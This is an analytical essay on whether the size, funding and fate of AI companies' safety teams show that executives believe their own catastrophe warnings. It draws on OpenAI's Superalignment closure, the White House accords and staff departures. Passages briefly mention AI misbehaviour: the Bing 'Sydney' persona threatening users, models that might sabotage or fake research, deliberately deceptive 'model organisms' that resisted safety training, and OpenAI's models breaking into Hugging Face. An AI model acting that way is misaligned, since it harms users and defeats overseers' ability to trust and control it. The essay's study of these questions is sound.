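The best evidence of a commercial return comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that researchers first developed it as a safety technique. Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote the 2017 paper that set out the method with five others. People pick the better of two examples of an AI's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the AI then trains to score well with that second model. The aim was to teach an AI goals that nobody could write down precisely.

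The method proved well suited to chatbots. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A company would pay for that improvement even if it had no concern about AI risk.

Safety work also prevents embarrassment. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in 2023, an alter ego called "Sydney" threatened users. Delaney and colleagues think a more robust system would have avoided this. This is only one example, and Microsoft survived it comfortably, but a company that sells AI to banks and hospitals has more to lose from a strange answer than one that offers a free search tool.

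AI companies now also need safety work because they rely on their own models. Nolan quotes Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. Misaligned behaviour could spoil that work or introduce weaknesses into the company's systems and future models. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. An executive with that plan needs models that don't sabotage or fake their work, so some alignment research is now quality control.

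Business customers give developers another reason, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* works out how it operates. The paper models one developer selling access to a language model to several competing firms. They could be travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

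a + b/N^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost when there is little safety training, N is the effective amount of safety training data, and β measures how quickly more data helps. If β is 0.5, for example, four times as much data halves the accident cost. An agency that does its own safety training keeps adding data until N reaches

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of data and A is the sensitivity of the agency's profit to its costs. With β at 0.5, a doubling of b, perhaps through heavier fines, raises the agency's chosen level of safety by 59%. The paper expressly leaves catastrophic risks out.

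The developer in this model pays nothing when an accident happens, but it can charge more for a safer product. Its investment in safety tends to rise with the number of firms it serves and with its bargaining power. A growing developer would therefore likely expand its safety work even if its leaders did not believe in the risk. The model also predicts that the developer may invest too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit. If a developer clearly spent more on safety than its customers would pay for, belief in the risk would be one possible explanation for the excess. These predictions are theoretical, and nobody has yet measured how much customers pay for safety.

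Anthropic has called the returns on its safety spending unclear, and safety can also drive customers away. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that it now warns investors in its public filing that the resulting dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Customers probably value a model that does what they ask, which is different from valuing a company that refuses some of their requests. Most safety staff work on making models do what customers ask, so commercial demand explains their hiring fairly well.

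A reputation for safety may also help with recruitment, as it did with Coxon. Delaney and colleagues expect it to attract better staff, and note that technical candidates can recognise impressive interpretability work even if customers can't.

The law gives companies mixed incentives to hire safety staff. Developers need staff to comply with rules such as the EU's AI Act, which requires safety evaluations of general-purpose AI. A company may prefer to design the tests itself so that they suit its product, and it may also make them easy to pass. Testing should help a company avoid accidents that lead to lawsuits. But research that uncovers a danger can increase a company's legal exposure, because a court may be more likely to find it negligent if it knew about the problem. A company that cared only about liability would want its safety staff to fix faults, but might be less keen for them to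 look for frightening ones.

### What the companies chose to study

If companies hire safety staff for commercial returns, those staff should be concentrated on profitable topics. Delaney and colleagues searched company websites and a large preprint server for papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the 80 papers they found into categories, then considered whether work in each category would improve a company's reputation, help it with regulation or make its products more useful.

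| Topic | Papers | Commercial reasons for or against |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes models more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | May lead to better models and attract researchers |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Reassure customers and satisfy regulators |
| Preventing models from seeking power | 3 | Could make models less useful |
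| Honesty | 3 | Makes answers more reliable |
| Safety by design | 2 | Too speculative to improve current products |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law and safety rules |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | May alarm the public and increase liability |
| Safety among interacting AI systems | 0 | Useful for agents, but blame for failures is unclear |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Little publicity value, but may allow wider use |

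The first four topics account for 69 of the 80 papers, or 86%. The researchers identified three other topics with few or no papers, which they didn't expect companies to gain much more reason to pursue. One was safety by design, which looks for kinds of AI that are inherently safer than today's, for instance because there are mathematically proven limits on what they can do. Another was model organisms of misalignment, which are small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise dangerous to study the problem, as biologists study disease in mice. The third was safety among interacting AI systems.

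This looks like good evidence for the commercial explanation, but it has weaknesses. Delaney and colleagues both counted the papers and judged the incentives, so they already knew which topics were popular when they explained why. They also set aside the values of employees and leaders, which they thought might lead companies to do more safety research than commercial incentives would suggest. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, and the researchers suspect this may be due more to its history and values than to any general business reason. Finally, some of the most popular topics would also appeal to people who believe the warnings, since anyone who feared a deceptive AI would want to be able to see inside it.

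Some of the incentives have changed in the two years since the study. Companies now sell agents that work in teams, and the Hugging Face break-in showed what a swarm of them could do. Research on how AI systems interact, and on keeping an untrustworthy model under control, now protects a company from the kinds of accidents that have already happened. The study predicted that work on control would grow if outside researchers showed it was promising.

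A later, broader study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), examined research on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies, including Meta and Microsoft, and six American universities. Safety and reliability papers made up 18% of the companies' total (383 of 2,157), compared with 13% of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and left research on ethics and bias to the universities. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as misinformation, medical and financial advice, or false answers.

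Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise findings that could alarm customers or regulators. Lawsuits have accused the start-up Character.ai of designing addictive chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. But false answers and coding errors cost customers money, so companies probably study them intensively and keep the results to themselves. Published papers therefore understate the share of safety staff who fix faults in products rather than work on problems that are safe to discuss in public.

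### Meta and Nvidia

If companies whose leaders dismiss the danger employ safety staff too, they must have reasons for hiring them other than fear of catastrophe.

For several years, Meta had safety teams while senior figures at the company dismissed warnings about AI. In July 2017 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios about AI were "pretty irresponsible". Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI taking over were "preposterously ridiculous", and told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." During the same period, Meta promised the White House that it would empower its safety teams, published safety research, and joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI.

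Meta is a weaker comparison now that LeCun has left and, in July 2026, its chief scientist signed the statement asking for tools to slow AI development. But Zuckerberg has given a reason for safety measures that doesn't depend on fear of extinction. At the White House in September 2026, he described several layers of auditing and controls and stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

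Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage by spreading end-of-the-world stories about AI. His company had made the same promise to the White House in September 2023. That year it also released NeMo Guardrails, software that keeps chatbots from straying off topic or giving unsafe answers. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, and businesses that trust their chatbots will presumably buy more of them. But its chip business makes Nvidia an imperfect comparison for a company like Anthropic, because chatbot failures mostly embarrass Nvidia's customers.

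Two companies are too few to show how common such teams are among non-believers, but they make a high figure more plausible. In the earlier illustration, 90% of companies with sincere leaders and 60% of the others would keep a sizeable team. If the 60% were 85% instead, the likelihood ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.06, and seeing a team would raise an observer's confidence that the leaders are sincere from 50% to only 51%.

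Even if having a safety team isn't evidence that executives believe their own warnings, the team's size may be. By McAleese's rough count, Anthropic had eight times as many technical safety researchers as Meta, a far larger company, while OpenAI had only three times as many. The gap between Anthropic and Meta is hard to explain by customer demand alone.

### When every company has to have a team

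Governments have also begun asking AI companies to have safety teams. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more companies did so in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. One of the eight commitments included "empowering trust and safety teams" and advancing AI safety research.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Meta scored 67% and Nvidia 50%.

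On safety teams, a company passed if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a start-up that scored 37% overall, passed. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders had warned of catastrophe, both failed. Their teams may still have been strong, because Wang and colleagues gave no credit for anything a company kept private. The promise was also so vague that it was hard to say what would break it, and the White House had set up no way to check.

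The overall scores are also weak evidence of belief. Anthropic met 24 of the 30 criteria and Meta met 20, a modest gap given how sharply their leading figures disagreed about the danger. The gap was wider between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which averaged 74%, and the other ten companies, which averaged 41%. Leading developers evidently published much more about their safety practices than other companies did, whatever their leaders thought about the risk of extinction.

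The next set of promises was more specific. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which "super intelligence" simply means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord calls for independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each has to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

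The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, but no signatory will want to be the only one without a safety team. Once all six have one, the likelihood ratio will be exactly 1, meaning that a team is just as likely at a company whose executives doubt the risk as at one whose executives believe in it. Only what a company does beyond the requirement can then help tell the two apart.

The accord's effect will differ between companies. If 30 people are enough to satisfy it but Anthropic's customers and regulators already justify 300, the accord hardly changes what Anthropic's headcount shows, since the first 300 would be uninformative without it. It matters more for xAI, where Olson counted only two or three people working full-time on safety in March. If xAI builds a team of 30 this month, we will learn that Musk wanted to keep a promise to the president, but nothing about whether he fears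 AI. Teams that companies built before the accord are as informative as they were before it, but keeping them will now be weaker evidence of what executives believe.

A common requirement may reduce risk even though it makes sincerity harder to judge. But the chemical industry's experience suggests that promises without penalties may not reduce risk. A leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and in 1989 the American chemical manufacturers' association started a programme called Responsible Care. Its members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. At first the association didn't require outside inspections or expel companies that fell short.

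*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American factories have to report. More heavily polluting companies were more likely to join. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Joining was therefore a poor sign of concern for the environment. Companies with bad records had the most to gain from membership, and they faced few checks on whether they met its requirements.

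The AI accord improves on the early version of Responsible Care by requiring outside auditors, but nobody has an equivalent of the emissions data. King and Lenox could compare companies' promises with the pounds of chemicals they released, whereas a safety team that prevents a catastrophe leaves no such record. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. That would make the promises harder to break, but it would also make compliance even weaker evidence that executives believe their own warnings.

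### The safety work that pays least

A company that doubts the risk would still hire safety staff whose work earns back its cost, so hiring them reveals little about what its executives believe. The best evidence of belief would be staff whose work such a company would have no reason to fund. RLHF and most testing don't meet that standard. Research on interacting agents and on control probably did in 2024, but it has since become useful to any company that sells agents.

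Research on model organisms is a better candidate for safety work that goes against a company's commercial interests. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model gives critics bad press to use against it, legislators an argument for regulation and plaintiffs' lawyers evidence that it knew of a danger. Anthropic's researchers pioneered this work anyway. In a 2024 paper, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to be deceptive and found that standard safety training generally failed to remove the deception. Delaney and colleagues thought Anthropic might continue such work against its commercial interests, which counts somewhat in the company's favour. A critic who thinks Anthropic uses fear as marketing would disagree, because a frightening experiment would then be good publicity.

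A company that makes its money by training ever larger models has almost no business reason to work on safety by design, which attracts little attention and does nothing for the current generation of products. It could also produce systems that are less capable than their competitors, at least at first. The British government has put £59m into one version of it, in which developers would prove mathematically that a system's risk stays below a set limit. A large team working on such a project would be the strongest evidence headcount could provide that a company's executives believe their own warnings.

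Even this evidence would have limits. If such researchers cost $1.5m each and are worth nothing to an executive who doubts the risk, the company would have to hire about 267 of them to cancel out a $400m gain from being believed, compared with 400 ordinary safety staff in the earlier example. Not having such a team would also prove little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction for longer than any AI company, moved away from its own work on the theoretical foundations of safe AI because it no longer expected significant results in time. An executive who believes the warnings could reach the same conclusion and fund interpretability instead.

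## How easily can a safety team be shut down or ignored?

A company that hires safety staff can still move them to other work, refuse them the computing power they need or ignore what they find. OpenAI is the best test of how much this matters, because since 2023 it has announced several teams to prepare for very powerful AI and closed at least three.

### The 20% promise

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), warned that such AI could cause human extinction and admitted that the company had no way of preventing it from going rogue. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then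 run it with vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported the next day. The team itself was less of a change, because many of its members already worked at OpenAI. Leike said that most of the company's existing alignment team had joined it.

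The team lasted ten months and apparently never got the compute it was promised. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had received nothing close to 20%. OpenAI reassessed the team's budget every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its researchers' requests for extra chips between budget meetings. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, including experiments in using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

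Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Goldman (2024), he told the staff who stayed that he believed they could change the culture. OpenAI closed the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Trends MENA's *OpenAI disbands team devoted to artificial intelligence risks* reported that the company said it had begun doing this weeks earlier, so the resignations may not have been the cause.

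Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They wanted to emphasise testing models under development more, and theories about making future ones safe less. OpenAI also said it was bringing the researchers into its main research organisation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a case for this, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. A researcher who works alongside the people training a model can influence it earlier than one who has to persuade them from outside. But once the team was gone, outsiders could no longer ask how much compute it was getting. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, judged the closure much more harshly.

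### Did OpenAI break its promise?

It is hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources said the company never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute coming in the fourth year. The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would become a smaller share of the company's total as it bought more chips. The table shows the share of OpenAI's compute that each reading would have required, on my assumption that the total doubled every year.

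| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 amount every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of that amount every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little for ten months without breaking its promise, since the four years don't end until July 2027. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams besides Superalignment to contribute, so it could have counted their compute too. A promise this loosely worded does little to constrain a company, because it is hard to tell when the company has broken it.

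The timing of the shortfall affects what we can infer from it about OpenAI's leaders. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when the board, including Sutskever, fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to win arguments over compute. The quarrel could explain the shortage even if Altman's view of the danger hadn't changed. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, OpenAI never began to keep its promise, as we would expect if its leaders wanted the credit more than the research. But a company-wide chip shortage could have had the same effect.

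Sutskever had made alignment his main research focus, so the announcement was good evidence of what he believed, but much weaker evidence about the people who would set the next quarter's budget.

### Credit now, costs later

A company gets credit for a safety team when it announces one, but it pays for the team month by month and can stop at any time. At the $1.5m per person assumed earlier, 25 people would cost $150m over four years but only about $31m over ten months. OpenAI didn't have to dismiss anyone to stop paying for safety research; it gave the staff other work.

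Being able to close a safety team early makes a long programme easier to fake than its advertised cost suggests. In the earlier example, executives who didn't believe their own warnings faced a net cost of $400m a year for a team of 400, or $1.6bn over four years. If they secretly planned to close the team after ten months, they would expect to pay only about $333m. They would then gain from an announcement that brought in $500m from impressed investors and recruits before the closure, even if they would never have paid for all four years.

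Closing a team early damages a company's credibility. Kahn wrote that the episode raised doubts about OpenAI's other public commitments. Announcements are credible largely because companies fear losing trust if they break them, but OpenAI still went on to close more teams.

### Three more reorganisations

OpenAI next closed its AGI Readiness team, which worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years to continue his work with fewer constraints (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI moved the other members elsewhere. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left soon afterwards, telling colleagues she couldn't see a place to continue that kind of work.

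Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right about them, they closed the team despite sharing at least some of his concern.

Some of the AGI Readiness team's projects were to move to a new group called Mission Alignment, according to beecom.pages.dev's *Openai Exodus Continues Agi Readiness Advisor Miles Brundage Resigns*. Altman had announced that group on 25 September 2024, with Joshua Achiam in charge. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had closed it too and transferred its seven employees. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist", studying how AI will change the world. According to Data Phoenix, Mission Alignment helped explain OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, and checked that the company's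 operations were consistent with it. Because this was not mainly technical safety work, the group's closure matters less than Superalignment's, but any projects it had taken over from AGI Readiness then needed a third team.

The most recent case, the reported closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team, is disputed. The team assesses whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, only weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and then added OpenAI's denial. OpenAI said the team still existed, with separate research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget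 apologised for its earlier story and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Both sides agree that senior staff now handle the different risks separately, but they disagree about whether those staff still form a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so OpenAI's safety headcount was probably about the same in June and August. Constantin thought the real change was that no single team could see all the catastrophic risks together any more, which a headcount would not have shown.

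### Size, budget, access and authority

A team's budget, its access to the chief executive and its power to stop a launch can all change while its size stays the same. With 20% of a company's compute, 25 researchers can run twenty times as many experiments as with 1%. The Superalignment team lost much of its access to the top of the company when Sutskever stopped coming to work. It doesn't seem to have had any power over launches, since OpenAI's announcement left the safety of current products such as ChatGPT to other staff.

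Letting a safety team delay a launch can cost a company more than the whole team's pay. If a new model would add 10% to Anthropic's revenue of about $68bn a year, a month's delay would cost the company roughly $570m in sales, more than the $450m that 300 safety staff cost in a year. An executive who doesn't believe the warnings might still pay 300 people to write advice, but would be reluctant to let even five of them delay a release. Even if a written policy gives the team that power, the company can rewrite the policy.

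Being hard to replace gives some researchers influence that no policy grants them. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for top researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that these researchers have repeatedly clashed with company strategy. OpenAI staff say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. A spokesperson said that internal debate was good, but that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its positions.

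If the staff are right, OpenAI's support for those bills may reflect its researchers' views more than its executives'. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers, so a safety team may help a company keep staff as well as recruit them. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash as well as to their staff.

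### What people who leave can tell us

Employees can see whether managers act on a safety report or approve a request for chips, so their testimony could reveal some of what a headcount misses. The Superalignment staff gave the most useful testimony because they described specific refusals and several people confirmed the same account, though they may have influenced one another.

Jacob Coxon's accusations against Anthropic and OpenAI were much less specific. His post of 8 September 2026 had more than 150 million views within two days. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) mainly criticizes him for giving no documents and no examples of leaders ignoring a warning. Ian Krietzberg, a reporter at Puck News, pointed out that Coxon wasn't revealing any non-public information about the companies' practices. Coxon may have had good legal reasons for that,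 but it leaves outsiders with his overall judgment and little they can check.

Coxon's judgment was sincere. Forlini reports that he gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, about ten weeks before the company sold shares to the public. By the estimate given earlier, the average Anthropic employee receives nearly $900,000 a year in shares, and a researcher in Coxon's position may have received more. Someone pretending to be afraid would have had to expect a larger reward from the publicity. He was still campaigning in November, when Nolan reports that he was among more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

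But Amodei did not give up any shares when Coxon did. Coxon's sacrifice is strong evidence of his own beliefs, and it makes him a more credible witness about his colleagues. It doesn't show what Amodei, the chief executive, believes.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned, to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wants to show that independent checks are possible. He writes that many of his former colleagues are "terrified", and that Hubinger, his former manager, means what he says about extinction. He adds that Hubinger had worked on the problem for almost a decade,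 starting long before language models made anyone rich. Benton doesn't accuse Anthropic's leaders of pretending to be worried.

This is good evidence about Hubinger, because Benton knew him well and no longer works for him. Benton's evidence about the chief executives is weaker, because he cites only the public statement on extinction that they signed.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October 2026. He called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson's job should have given him a good view of how the company handled safety, so his criticism deserves some weight. But a company's culture can be broken even if its chief executive fears the risks of AI, especially if that executive is also in a hurry.

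People have been leaving OpenAI over safety for years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in 2024, said he had "gradually lost trust" in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. Seven employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, and several former employees told Nolan they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Some said personal conflict between Altman and Amodei also contributed. Amodei's departure, unlike Coxon's, is evidence about what an executive believes, but an ambitious person might also start a company for reasons unrelated to safety.

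### Who speaks and who stays quiet

People who resign in protest are not a fair sample of a safety team. Suppose 180 people on a team of 200 trust the company's leaders. If 5% of those 180 and 30% of the other 20 leave in a year, the departures will include nine people who trust the leaders and six who don't. The nine probably won't announce their reasons, so the public will hear only from the six critics, even though 90% of the team trusted the leaders.

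The opposite bias existed at OpenAI until at least May 2024. Departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign or broke it. A former employee's silence while these terms were in force therefore doesn't show that they were satisfied. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously partly because of the agreement. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

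Staff who stay have salaries and shares to protect, which gives them a reason to defend their employer, but they also know more recent facts than people who have left. Some of Coxon's colleagues supported his warning and kept their jobs. Benton writes that many safety researchers he knows feel their companies are trapped in a race, so staying doesn't mean a researcher approves of how the company behaves.

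Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. That seems plausible given how fast it has grown, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders are insincere, because a founder's attitudes are harder to pass on to 5,000 people than to 50.

### The October dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers. They were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on handling sensitive information, and the Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not say what the information was or who received it, according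 to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. OpenAI said it dismissed them for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, so critics could easily suspect that OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out. The dismissals were awkward for Altman, who had promised less than three weeks earlier to let outside evaluators into the company.

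A leader who feared catastrophe would also want strict secrecy rules, since a leak could help someone steal or misuse a dangerous model. We don't know what the three researchers shared, so I don't think we can treat their dismissal as evidence for either side. Losing three people barely changes a safety headcount of about 200, but the remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders, even when they have something important to report.

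### Political donations

Staff also show their views through political donations. In the June 2026 primary for a New York congressional seat, Brockman wanted Alex Bores to lose because Bores supported states' right to pass AI safety rules. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that the OpenAI employees who donated the most still gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. At Anthropic, employees and executives supported the same side.

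The OpenAI donations are more informative, because employees there gave their own money against the wishes of the company's president and had little to gain from it at work. They suggest that support for regulation at OpenAI isn't just a corporate position. Anthropic's staff may have been equally sincere, but their donations also matched their employer's policy and might have pleased their managers. The large donors at either company may not be typical of its staff.

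### How a team can shrink without a change of mind

A safety team can also shrink because people leave, without anyone deciding to cut it. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left by August 2024. The drop alone doesn't show whether Altman had stopped believing in the danger, because staff could also have left after losing confidence in him while his beliefs stayed the same.

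A change in how quickly staff leave can greatly alter the size of a safety team, even if hiring stays the same. A company that hires 30 safety researchers a year and loses a tenth of its team annually will end up with a team of about 300. If a fifth leave each year instead, the team will shrink towards 150. Staff might leave faster because they have become more frightened, because a share sale has made them rich enough to stop working, or because they think they can do more good elsewhere. Benton's move from Anthropic to METR reduced Anthropic's safety headcount by one.

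On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, made resignations from safety teams more likely with an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). If many people follow his advice, safety headcount could fall furthest at the companies with the most safety-minded employees, even if their leaders are the most worried in the industry. The researchers who stay might also be the least inclined to object to a launch, so a team could lose more influence than the drop in headcount would indicate.

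Executives can't force people to stay, but they decide whether to replace those who leave. They can raise pay, offer more compute or give the team more authority, and executives who feared catastrophe would have a strong reason to try. A team that stays half empty for a year while the company hires hundreds of other researchers is therefore more worrying than a sudden wave of resignations, but we would still need to know whether the company had stopped looking for safety researchers or good candidates had stopped accepting its offers.

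## Does a small safety team show that the warnings are insincere?

Critics of AI companies cite small safety teams more often than defenders cite large ones. When Olson made her count in March, she wrote that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called the investment "a rounding error" next to the money going into more powerful systems. A reader could easily conclude that the companies' warnings of catastrophe are insincere.

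Of the 100 companies in the earlier illustration, 50 have sincere leaders. Five of those 50 (10%) have no sizeable safety team, and neither do 20 of the other 50 (40%). An observer who finds that a company has no such team would therefore lower their confidence in its leaders' sincerity from 50% to 20%, since sincere leaders run only five of the 25 companies without one. Finding a team would raise that confidence only to 60%, a smaller change because having a team is more common than lacking one.

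This result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows for an observer who starts at 50%.

| Believers with no sizeable team | Non-believers with no sizeable team | Confidence after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 30% | 40% | 43% |
| 10% | 15% | 40% |

The last row uses the higher estimate suggested by Meta and Nvidia, that 85% of non-believers would keep a safety team. If nearly every company has one for commercial reasons, a company without one is unusual whatever its leaders think. Apart from that estimate, most of the disagreement is about the first column, which shows how often people who feared catastrophe would employ hardly anyone to prevent it.

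### Newport's argument

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, expects people who believe such warnings to do much more than build a large safety team. In a June 2026 New York Times essay, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, he accused AI companies of solemnly describing the harm their products will do while acting helpless to prevent it. He was responding to an Anthropic report that warned that AI able to design its own successors might escape human control. Anthropic wrote that the world should slow down "if it were possible", but suggested it would have to keep going as long as the "least cautious" developers did. Newport asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that the company could do nothing to prevent it.

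His argument has three premises:

1. The companies either believe that their systems have a real chance of causing enormous harm, or they don't.
2. Anyone who believed this would be morally obliged to stop at once, and to use every resource to make other companies stop.
3. The companies have done neither.

It follows that the executives are either behaving monstrously or frightening people with warnings they don't believe, which Newport considers equally monstrous. He doesn't say which is true. To conclude that the warnings are insincere, a critic has to add a fourth premise, that executives who believed the warnings would do what morality requires.

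The choice between believing and not believing is fair enough, as long as "a real chance" has a definite meaning. But the motives Newport lists for insincere warnings, such as a share sale or a search for talent, could also motivate someone who believes every word. The claim that the companies haven't stopped also still holds. Even Amodei's September essay, which asked for slower progress, ruled out a halt.

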